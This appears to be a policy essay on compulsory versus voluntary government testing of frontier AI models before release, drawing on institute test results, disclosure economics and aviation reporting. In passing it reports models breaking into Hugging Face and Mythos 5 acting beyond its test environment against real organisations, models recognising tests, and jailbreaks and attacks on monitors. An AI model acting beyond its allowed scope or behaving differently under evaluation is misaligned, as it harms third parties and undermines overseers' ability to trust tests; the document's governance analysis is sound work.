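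One reason to accept that inference is that a law can give testers access to the wrong thing. Outside testers have often examined a model's final checkpoint shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that some of the most severe risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and that others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Its example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo says that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this. If that is right, officials with a legal right to test every final checkpoint would have missed it too.

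A law would also have to define what is to be tested. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), any British requirement would need to specify whether it covered only the base model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. An agent can do far more harm, but testers are less sure how to assess one. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say that many existing methods suit agents poorly because agents act on their own over time and pursue open-ended goals. They want a research plan for measurement as a basis for governing these systems.

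*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines seven design questions, including what an assessment should cover, how long it should last, what evaluators may disclose and how they should escalate a serious concern. The paper covers assessments that companies agree to host, but a legislator making them compulsory would have to answer the same questions.

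*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes a problem that could affect either compulsory or voluntary testing. When officials govern by a metric, people start to optimise for the metric instead of what it is supposed to track. Gasser et al. think AI makes this harder to avoid, partly because models can recognise a test and work out its purpose. A legal penalty would strengthen the incentive to optimise for the score, but developers would also have that incentive under voluntary testing if customers and investors watched the score closely.

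The testers' skill also matters. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* recommends that Congress give an American testing agency permanent legal authority, adequate funding and well-paid, nonpartisan experts. Such a law need not compel developers to do anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a concern about errors that nobody is in a position to catch. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money. The scheme would remain voluntary, and government agencies would keep the final decision.

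The consequences of a test result also matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's proposed federal framework, in which the evaluator cannot block a release, with another that could block or reverse one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. Whether a test is informative is partly a separate question from whether anyone acts on it, because a report can change every reader's estimate of a model's danger and still lead to no action. But the consequences of a result also affect its quality. A power to block releases could make a test more useful to the public but also harder to trust, because developers would have more to lose.

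The weak point in this view is that somebody has to choose the design, and a developer that can refuse access can also refuse a test it dislikes or accept only a mild version of it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect companies more than people. Supporters of compulsion can therefore agree that design matters most but argue that testers need a law to get a good design. Defenders of voluntary access can answer that skilled testers have already negotiated deep access without such a law.

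### What the three views share

All sides agree that governments should not simply trust companies' own tests. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding case for what became AISI, said that developers' safety research followed no common standard. It added that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. In October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister who defends voluntary access, made much the same case for independent expertise. He told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own products (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). His critics share his reasons for state testing but disagree with him about how the state should obtain the models.

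They also agree that present methods are immature. The Ada Lovelace Institute says evaluations are easy to manipulate, and the Tony Blair Institute lists running them effectively as an open problem in AI governance. Both want testers to have technical expertise and be independent of the companies they assess.

Several participants also accept part of an opposing case. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which considers the lack of statutory access powers a gap, says that voluntary cooperation and talented staff have made AISI's work possible and that Britain must protect both. The Tony Blair Institute, which wants AISI to remain a trusted partner of industry, accepts binding duties on developers. Frazier, who joined Ball in arguing for a voluntary testing period, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. These positions could be consistent, because much of the dispute is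 about predictions of how developers and models would respond to a law.

### Five points in dispute

1. Does voluntary access leave important gaps? A gap might be a developer that never takes part, but it might also be a model that arrives too late, or in a different version from the one on sale. If testers already see the most dangerous models in good time, compulsion has little to add and its costs weigh more heavily.

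2. Does forced disclosure cost candour? It does only if developers now tell testers useful things that nobody requested and would stop doing so under a legal duty. If they already reveal no more than their agreements require, a statute has little candour to destroy.

3. Would developers tune their models to the test? They would have a motive if failure could delay a launch, and an opportunity if they could predict the tasks. The dispute is about how much of their preparation would improve only the score.

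4. Does a model's own behaviour in tests depend on the regime? Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access to deal with deceptive models that can recognise a test. A law could secure that access, but it could also make tests more uniform and so easier to recognise.

5. Can a statute prevent these losses? Legislators might limit how enforcement teams use what engineers volunteer, for example, or let testers change their tasks without notice. If such rules work, the fears about candour and tuning are reasons to draft the law carefully rather than reasons to do without one. If they do not, a government would have to decide how much information about each model it would give up in order to see more of them.

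## What governments have seen under voluntary access

The case for a legal duty starts from what testers miss under voluntary access. In 2024 they seemed to miss a great deal, since most of the largest developers had reportedly not given AISI early access. Governments have seen far more since then. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said that its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anyone who argues for compulsion on grounds of coverage now has to show which models, or which facts about them, testers still miss, and that a law would give testers access to them.

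### Joint tests and repaired safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to test models together and share access to them. *Updates on AISI's work* lists two joint reports from later that year, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November) and OpenAI's o1 (18 December). AISI acknowledged in October 2024 that time for testing was short.

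The testers found that publicly known methods usually got past the safeguards built into Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that o1 solved more of a public set of hacking tasks than the earlier models they compared it with. Both models were already on sale when the reports appeared, so the findings came too late to help the public judge the launches. The tests are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that two competing developers would give two governments access to unreleased models without a law requiring it.

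In 2025 the work turned towards repairing safeguards. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's then director (Beaumont, 2025), reported that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards that work for almost any harmful request). In response, OpenAI repaired prototype safeguards between rounds of attack, and Anthropic has said that one discovery led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

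This is the best evidence that voluntary testing changes products, but it comes from cases where companies find it easiest to cooperate. A company wants to find flaws in its safeguards before criminals do, and can often fix them without delaying a launch. It has less reason to cooperate when a problem has no quick fix, for instance when the model itself turns out to be much more dangerous than the company expected.

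One American case came closer to such a conflict. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company would begin with a limited rollout. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI therefore changed its plans after giving officials information about an unreleased model, but it is unclear whether a CAISI test prompted the request. OpenAI also may not have felt free to refuse, because it had just watched the government force Anthropic to disable two products.

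CAISI's more than 40 evaluations are a substantial body of work, but the total doesn't show what share of models CAISI has tested. Some of the evaluations may be repeat tests of the same model, or tests of models that anyone can download.

Voluntary access has also extended beyond the models. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that leading companies use to watch their own AI systems. Supporters of compulsion often assume that officials would need a legal power to get this kind of access.

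### AISI's cyber tests in 2026

The AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability give the most detailed public record of what a government can learn without a legal power to demand access. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the institute's tests of a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model completed 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, a level at which every model had failed until April 2025. Testers also instructed it to attack simulated networks, allowing up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It was the first model to finish the simulated company-network attack mentioned earlier, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

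Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs physical equipment. The testers cautioned that this failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems, because it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computer systems. Its performance was still improving at the token limit, so the scores are a minimum. On the other hand, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

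Within weeks AISI had a newer checkpoint of the same model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this checkpoint completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on the first simulation could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in more than a third of such comparisons. Completing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is stronger evidence of progress. Anyone who took the April failure on Cooling Tower as the model's limit would have been wrong by mid-May. A law that guaranteed one test before release would not have corrected that mistake, but Anthropic provided a second version without any legal duty to do so.

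OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the company-network attack, again without active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If the MP Charlie Maynard was right that AISI could not verify the model's final configuration, AISI may have tested a slightly different version from the one customers received.

These two results were informative in the sense set out earlier, because they changed experts' estimates. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, although AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

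By the end of the year, the company-network simulation had become too easy to separate the strongest models, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) built harder ones. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore overstates what the model could do from a normal start, and it doesn't measure the public version with its safeguards on.

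Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "critical" rating for the cyber abilities of both models. This confirmation would have been informative mainly to people who suspected that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity, since AISI had no product to sell.

AISI reports the token limits and numbers of attempts for its tests of Mythos Preview, but not how many days its testers had or on what terms Anthropic gave them the model. It also doesn't record any change Anthropic made in response. Its advice, to install security updates promptly and control access to systems, was for organisations that such a model might attack. A test can be valuable without affecting the model, because defenders can use the warning.

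### The Mythos models by date

AISI, which had no legal power to demand access, was testing Mythos Preview in April 2026. The European Union can fine a developer for refusing access, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 only by September. This five-month gap is weak evidence that cooperation gets officials access earlier than legislation does, because of the events in between.

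In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) explains. A law designed for models on the European market would arguably have barely applied to one supplied only to chosen partners. AISI was in effect another trusted partner, with unusual expertise to offer in return for access.

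On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class for wider use, and the more restricted Mythos 5. AISI had access to both before release. The gap is therefore about three months, rather than about five, when the same model is compared on both sides.

The American export-control directive against both models followed later in June. Its temporary restrictions essentially banned foreigners from using either model, and could have delayed a European test whatever European law required. In July, AISI was testing Mythos 5 again, with the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

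The European Commission's power to fine developers began only on 2 August, so for most of the period between the British and European tests, neither the EU nor Britain could punish a refusal. The compulsory powers also belong to the Commission's AI Office, and ENISA is a separate body. If ENISA negotiated its own access to Mythos 5, both arrangements were voluntary, and the British one started earlier and had a more experienced institute behind it.

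The next release weakened the British side of the comparison. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cites the Financial Times in reporting that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI for pre-release testing, although it gave access to similar American organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before. The model had relaxed safeguards and was designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so it was the kind of model that AISI exists to test. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with developers, including Anthropic.

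The sequence shows that voluntary access can be early, deep and repeated, but can also disappear between one version of a model and the next. It doesn't show that European law slowed anyone down. Now that the Commission's powers are in force, a fairer comparison would follow a new model that Anthropic offers in both markets.

### The White House asks to go first

At first the absence of Mythos 5.1 looked like Anthropic's own decision. On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported a different explanation: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were a senior administration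 official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

The senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". According to Jones, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September, the week of its release, which is hard to reconcile with that policy. Either American testers had already finished testing Astra, or the policy was newer or less strict than the official suggested.

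The delay the White House requested could end British pre-deployment testing even if nobody decides to end it. Under the June executive order, American testers may have a model for up to 30 days, and the developer has a strong commercial incentive to launch as soon as they finish. If a British institute has to wait until then, it may get the model on the same day as customers.

A second institute's test is worth having even when the first is competent. Suppose each institute detects 80% of dangerous models and their misses are independent. One institute alone would miss 20%, but both would miss only 4%. British and American testers share methods, so they are probably more likely to miss the same models, and the real benefit would be smaller.

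The restriction seems to have been brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The president's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment.

Even so, the interruption came at a busy time. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get access to the new models, but neither company confirmed this. Press reports on the dispute name five models that the two companies launched that month, including Astra and Mythos 5.1. AISI tested one of the five before release and did not test another, and the public cannot be sure about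 the other three. It could therefore have tested between one and four of the five models before release, or 20% to 80%.

A British law would probably not have prevented this. It would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to refuse a White House request that had no stated legal force. But under a binding order such as the June directive, a company would have had to break either American or British law. American developers would probably obey the government that controls their exports and keep the model out of Britain. The largest known interruption to AISI's access is therefore good evidence that voluntary access is fragile, but weaker evidence that Britain could secure access by legislating alone.

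### Which gaps a law could close

A law could close the gap left by short testing windows more directly than the other gaps in voluntary access. Outside testers had only about a week with two of Anthropic's models, which is barely enough for AISI's automated tests and too short for the studies that would best show whether a model helps real people do harm. A statutory minimum would delay every developer equally, so none would fall behind its competitors by giving testers that time. It would also need to cover later versions, since AISI noted in 2024 that new tools, further training and techniques invented by outsiders can all increase a model's abilities after release.

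Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to test before release. In August 2026 the Trump administration met technology companies to finalise its pre-release security review, but the review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Governments can test open-weight models without permission after release, but by then the public can use them too, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

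This gap matters less for predicting what models can do than for stopping a dangerous release. In July 2026 AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI found that China's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models. Tests of closed models therefore gave a few months' warning of what open-weight models would soon do, at least in cybersecurity. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the warning is getting shorter. A British or American law requiring access could cover American companies that release open-weight models, but neither government could easily make a Chinese developer hand over a model before publishing it.

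Some gaps come from the testers' own choices. AISI has used the computing power spent on training as one guide to which models to test, and admitted in 2024 that its focus on the most advanced general-purpose systems could miss other dangerous ones. A specialised biology model might need far less computing power and still help someone make a weapon. AISI had begun to study open-weight protein models by October 2026. The EU's presumption of systemic risk also depends on computing power, so a compulsory scheme that used the same threshold could also miss specialised models.

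Developers may also hold back information about models that they do submit. For example, AISI's researchers could not read GPT-5's full written reasoning. Developers may also withhold the detailed rules that they train a model to follow, which AISI does not mention in its account of the Mythos Preview tests. Suppose a developer has trained a model to attack a network only when it sees written permission from the owner. Testers who know the rule can supply a permission letter and measure what the model can do. Testers who don't know it may conclude that the model is unable to attack the network when it is only following the rule. A law could require developers to hand over written rules, although it would be harder to make them disclose rules that staff apply in training but never write down.

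### Counting submissions and refusals

Nobody outside the institutes and companies can calculate how large these gaps are. AISI and CAISI have published totals, but not the share of major models they tested. Measuring coverage would require a list of every major model that developers released or used internally, including those no government tested, with a few facts about each.

| Fact about each model | What it would help to settle |
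|---|---|
| Whether the institute asked for access, and whether the developer agreed, delayed or refused | How many models testers missed because of a refusal, and how many because they lacked staff or never asked |
| Dates of first access, internal use and release | How often testers had enough time before the model could do harm |
| Versions tested and the version released | Whether the results apply to the product on sale |
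| Access level, safeguards-off versions and documents provided | How much confidence a reassuring result deserves |
| Any order or request from another government | Whether a domestic law could have secured access |
| Changes to the model, its safeguards or the launch after testing | Whether the findings affected what the developer did |

An institute could publish most of this without revealing a company's secrets or explaining how to defeat a safeguard. It might hesitate, because a public list of refusals would embarrass the companies it relies on, and its agreements may limit what it can publish. Parliament or Congress could require such a list without requiring any developer to submit a model. This requirement would be a much smaller step than compulsory access, and the list would show whether compulsory access was necessary.

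Testers would need more than the list to learn whether developers withhold their most dangerous models. They could test the withheld models after release, using the same tasks and token limits as for the submitted ones. If the two groups performed alike, refusals would mostly reflect timing, staffing or politics. If the withheld models were consistently more dangerous, that would be the first direct evidence of self-selection.

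Even this comparison would be slow, because there are few leading models. Suppose testers judged 3 of 20 submitted models and 6 of 20 withheld models to be dangerous. Withheld models would appear twice as likely to be dangerous, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 45% of the time if the two groups were equally dangerous. Finer measurements, such as the number of steps each model completed in a simulated attack, would give an answer sooner than a count of dangerous models. Testers would have to run these comparisons soon after release, before new tools and further training changed what the models could do.

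## What developers reveal when disclosure is forced

A complete record of which models governments had tested would still omit what developers know about those models but don't disclose. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, usually one in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyers do. Their models suggest that a duty to disclose works well when the seller already has the evidence, but can backfire when the seller can choose not to look for it.

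### When silence gives a developer away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* separately showed that sellers may reveal nearly everything even when no law requires it. The argument requires that buyers can verify the evidence, that showing it is free, and that buyers know the seller has it.

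Suppose every developer has measured how dangerous its model is on a scale from 1 to 10, with each score equally common, and wants outsiders to think the model is safe. If all the developers kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average score, 5.5, so developers with scores of 1 to 5 would gain by publishing. The average among the silent would then be 8, so those with a 6 or 7 would publish too. That would raise the average to 9, so those with an 8 would publish, followed by those with a 9. Only developers with a 10 would still be silent, and outsiders could infer their score from their silence.

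Real markets follow this pattern only partly. Alan Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings before and after American law required nutrition labels. Nearly all the low-fat dressings already had labels, but many of the fattier ones did not, and the fattiest lost sales once labels became mandatory. So shoppers had not treated a missing label as harshly as the theory predicts. In that market, shoppers learned something new from compulsory labels, and the makers could not avoid knowing how much fat their dressings contained.

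Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) explains one reason for the silence. If outsiders can't tell whether a seller has any evidence, a seller with bad evidence can pass for one with none. Suppose that only half the developers in the example have measured their models. Many of the silent ones then have nothing to report, so outsiders assume that a silent developer's score is about 6.4. A developer with a 6 gains by publishing, but those with scores of 7 to 10 do better by keeping quiet. If outsiders knew that nine in ten developers had measured their models, only those with a 9 or 10 would keep quiet.

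AI testing is closer to Dye's case than to Grossman's and Milgrom's. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run, and silence often has an innocent explanation, such as the White House request that apparently kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Developers' results are also hard to verify, because a transcript can prove that a model failed a task but not that the developer tried hard to make it succeed.

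Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows that a seller may also keep fairly good news to itself if publishing it would help competitors. An AI developer that refuses to publish its training data might be hiding a danger or protecting a trade secret, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### How a duty can discourage testing

Developers decide which tests to run, and a disclosure law can affect that decision. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite model a seller who chooses privately whether to test a product. Without a disclosure law, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, so a seller gains little by not testing. If disclosure is required and sellers comply, buyers infer that a silent seller never ran the test and treat the product as average, so the seller may prefer not to test.

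Suppose a developer is considering an internal test that has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous capability. The test is worth 10 to the developer, perhaps because it would help engineers improve the model. If officials learn of the danger, the release will be delayed, costing the developer 100. The developer runs the test if it can keep the result private. If it must hand the result over, the expected cost is 20% of 100, or 20, which exceeds the benefit of 10, so it doesn't run the test and neither the company nor the government learns about any danger.

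The duty to disclose discourages the most informative tests first. If the chance of finding a danger were only 5%, the expected loss would be 5 and the developer would still run the test. Officials could therefore receive many honest, reassuring results while the developer quietly dropped the tests most likely to worry officials.

A lot depends on the figure of 10. A company that sells a coding model has to measure how well the model codes, and much of that testing is also relevant to hacking, so the company can hardly give it up to avoid a disclosure law. A long study of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon has far less commercial value, so a duty to disclose is more likely to discourage it. Fear of lawsuits or of a real disaster would also raise the value of testing, and a developer that expected heavy losses from a missed danger might run the test even at an expected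 cost of 20.

Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) is more favourable to compulsory disclosure. Shavell argues that sellers who are allowed to hide bad results can have too strong an incentive to investigate, since a good result raises the price even if nobody can put the knowledge to use. A duty to disclose weakens that incentive. If the information does help buyers, the price they are willing to pay still rewards the seller for finding it. It is doubtful that the price would adequately reward finding dangerous AI capabilities, because many of the people at risk are not customers, so the price does not reflect the harm to them.

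Legislators could require developers to run the test as well as disclose the result, but somebody would have to define an adequate test. A perfunctory version that found the danger only a quarter as often would have an expected cost of 5, so the developer would be willing to run it. California's SB 53 faces a version of this problem. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Officials can check a company's claims about a test it ran much more easily than they can notice that it skipped one.

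### When the government runs the test

A government that tests the model itself gets a result whether or not the developer wants one. The developer then has less reason to stay ignorant, since officials may find the danger anyway, and may again have reason to run its own test.

Suppose the developer's internal test always finds the danger if it exists, and the law requires the developer to hand over the result. The table shows how the choice depends on the skill of the government's testers.

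| Chance that the government finds an existing danger | Expected cost of delay with no internal test | Extra expected cost of an internal test | Does the developer run a test worth 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | No |
| 40% | 8 | 12 | No |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 16 | 4 | Yes |

A developer has little to lose by looking for dangers first if officials would find 80% of them on their own, and an early warning may give its engineers time to fix the problem. The developer is still better off not looking if officials would find only 40%.

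But officials' ability to find dangers depends partly on the advice engineers volunteer about how to elicit a model's capabilities, and a law can't easily compel that advice. Suppose officials would find 80% of dangers with the engineers' help and 40% without it. A developer that had not run its own test would double its expected loss from delay, from 8 to 16, by helping. It loses least by skipping the internal test and giving only the help the law requires, which leaves the government with a 40% chance of finding the danger.

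A voluntary scheme with no government tests would do better than this only if developers tested their models and reported more than 40% of the dangers they found. Companies that fear a delay might not report that many. The cost of 100 also does not depend on who has the legal right to the model, because a developer in a voluntary scheme would be just as reluctant to help if it expected a bad result to delay its launch.

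### What pilots and controllers report

Nobody has measured these effects in AI, but American aviation has run protected voluntary reporting alongside compulsory reporting for about 50 years. In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

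The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a national safety reporting scheme in 1975. The FAA soon decided that people would speak more freely to an organisation that could not punish them, so in 1976 it transferred the scheme to NASA. Under this Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA does not use them to enforce its rules unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

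NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports, many of them about mistakes that no one else would have noticed. This shows that people will volunteer a great deal of unfavourable information if they are protected, but not how common each kind of mistake is. NASA warns that some people know about the system or trust it more than others do, so the number of reports gives only a minimum for the number of events. The protection also skews the reports, because a pilot who suspects that a controller saw the aircraft at the wrong altitude has an extra reason to file one.

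Compulsory reporting has different gaps. Operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. These events are hard to hide, so the Board gets a fairly complete count, but it hears much less about near misses that only the pilots noticed.

Air traffic control is a more direct comparison. American controllers had long been required to report operational errors, such as letting two aircraft get too close, and could be disciplined for them. In 2008 the FAA began to introduce a voluntary, non-punitive reporting programme. Recorded errors then rose by 53%, from 1,234 in 2009 to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed the increase to better reporting, which would mean that controllers had been leaving hundreds of errors a year unreported because they feared discipline.

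The Transportation Department's inspector general disputed that explanation in a 2013 audit. Software had detected such errors automatically for years at the centres that handle aircraft between airports, but errors there had risen by 39%. Controllers' candour could not explain that part of the increase. Without the software, officials could easily have attributed it to more honest reporting and missed a growing safety problem.

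These American cases combine a duty to report with punishment for what a report reveals, but a law could separate the two. Denmark did this in 2001, when it required air traffic controllers to report incidents but promised confidentiality and freedom from penalties to those who did. Peter Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, says that reports rose from 15 in the year before the law to 980 in its first year. Some of the new reports were probably trivial, and the change came with a campaign to win controllers' trust. But such a large increase makes it hard to believe that a legal duty must reduce candour, and the threat of punishment seems to have mattered much more.

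Candour is harder to protect among AI developers than among pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few leading developers that anyone who reads about an unusual model can probably guess who made it. A developer that reports a problem could also put a product worth billions of dollars at risk, which a pilot who reports a mistake rarely does. The aviation example is therefore a stronger argument for protecting individual engineers who speak up than for expecting companies to be candid.

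### Who controls what evaluators publish

The best evidence from the AI industry itself concerns private evaluators, because governments say little about the terms of their access. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could carry secrets to competitors. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

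A third person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. This is Verrecchia's problem in practice. If a developer removes a chart of how much computing power it spends on each kind of training, it may be hiding its methods from a competitor, a worrying trend from the public, or both.

The terms were already changing when the story appeared. According to sources summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it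 did not want to approve whole reports, it usually removed secret details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

These accounts come from unnamed sources and from companies with reputations to protect, so the published terms of actual evaluations are better evidence. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked under several sets of terms in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study of AI agents used inside four companies. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could redact its own non-public information, or withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of that information. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly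 defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

Letting a company withdraw silently is more troubling than leaving out a weak and marginal claim, which is ordinary editing. If a company could leave after seeing where the study was heading, readers can't know whether the companies in the published study are typical. All four named participants stayed in this time, but the same option in a later study could produce the ambiguous silence that Dye described.

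METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it about Claude Mythos 5.1, the model that AISI did not get before release. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. This arrangement lets an evaluator learn a lot from a cooperative company but gives it few ways to discover what the company left out.

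### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most revealing case is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study assessed a company rather than testing one model before release, but it shows how much a developer may disclose when no law compels it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the arrangement "employee-like access".

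METR called the access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The access included data on each stage of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's estimates of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Testers would learn little of this if they could only query a finished model.

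METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

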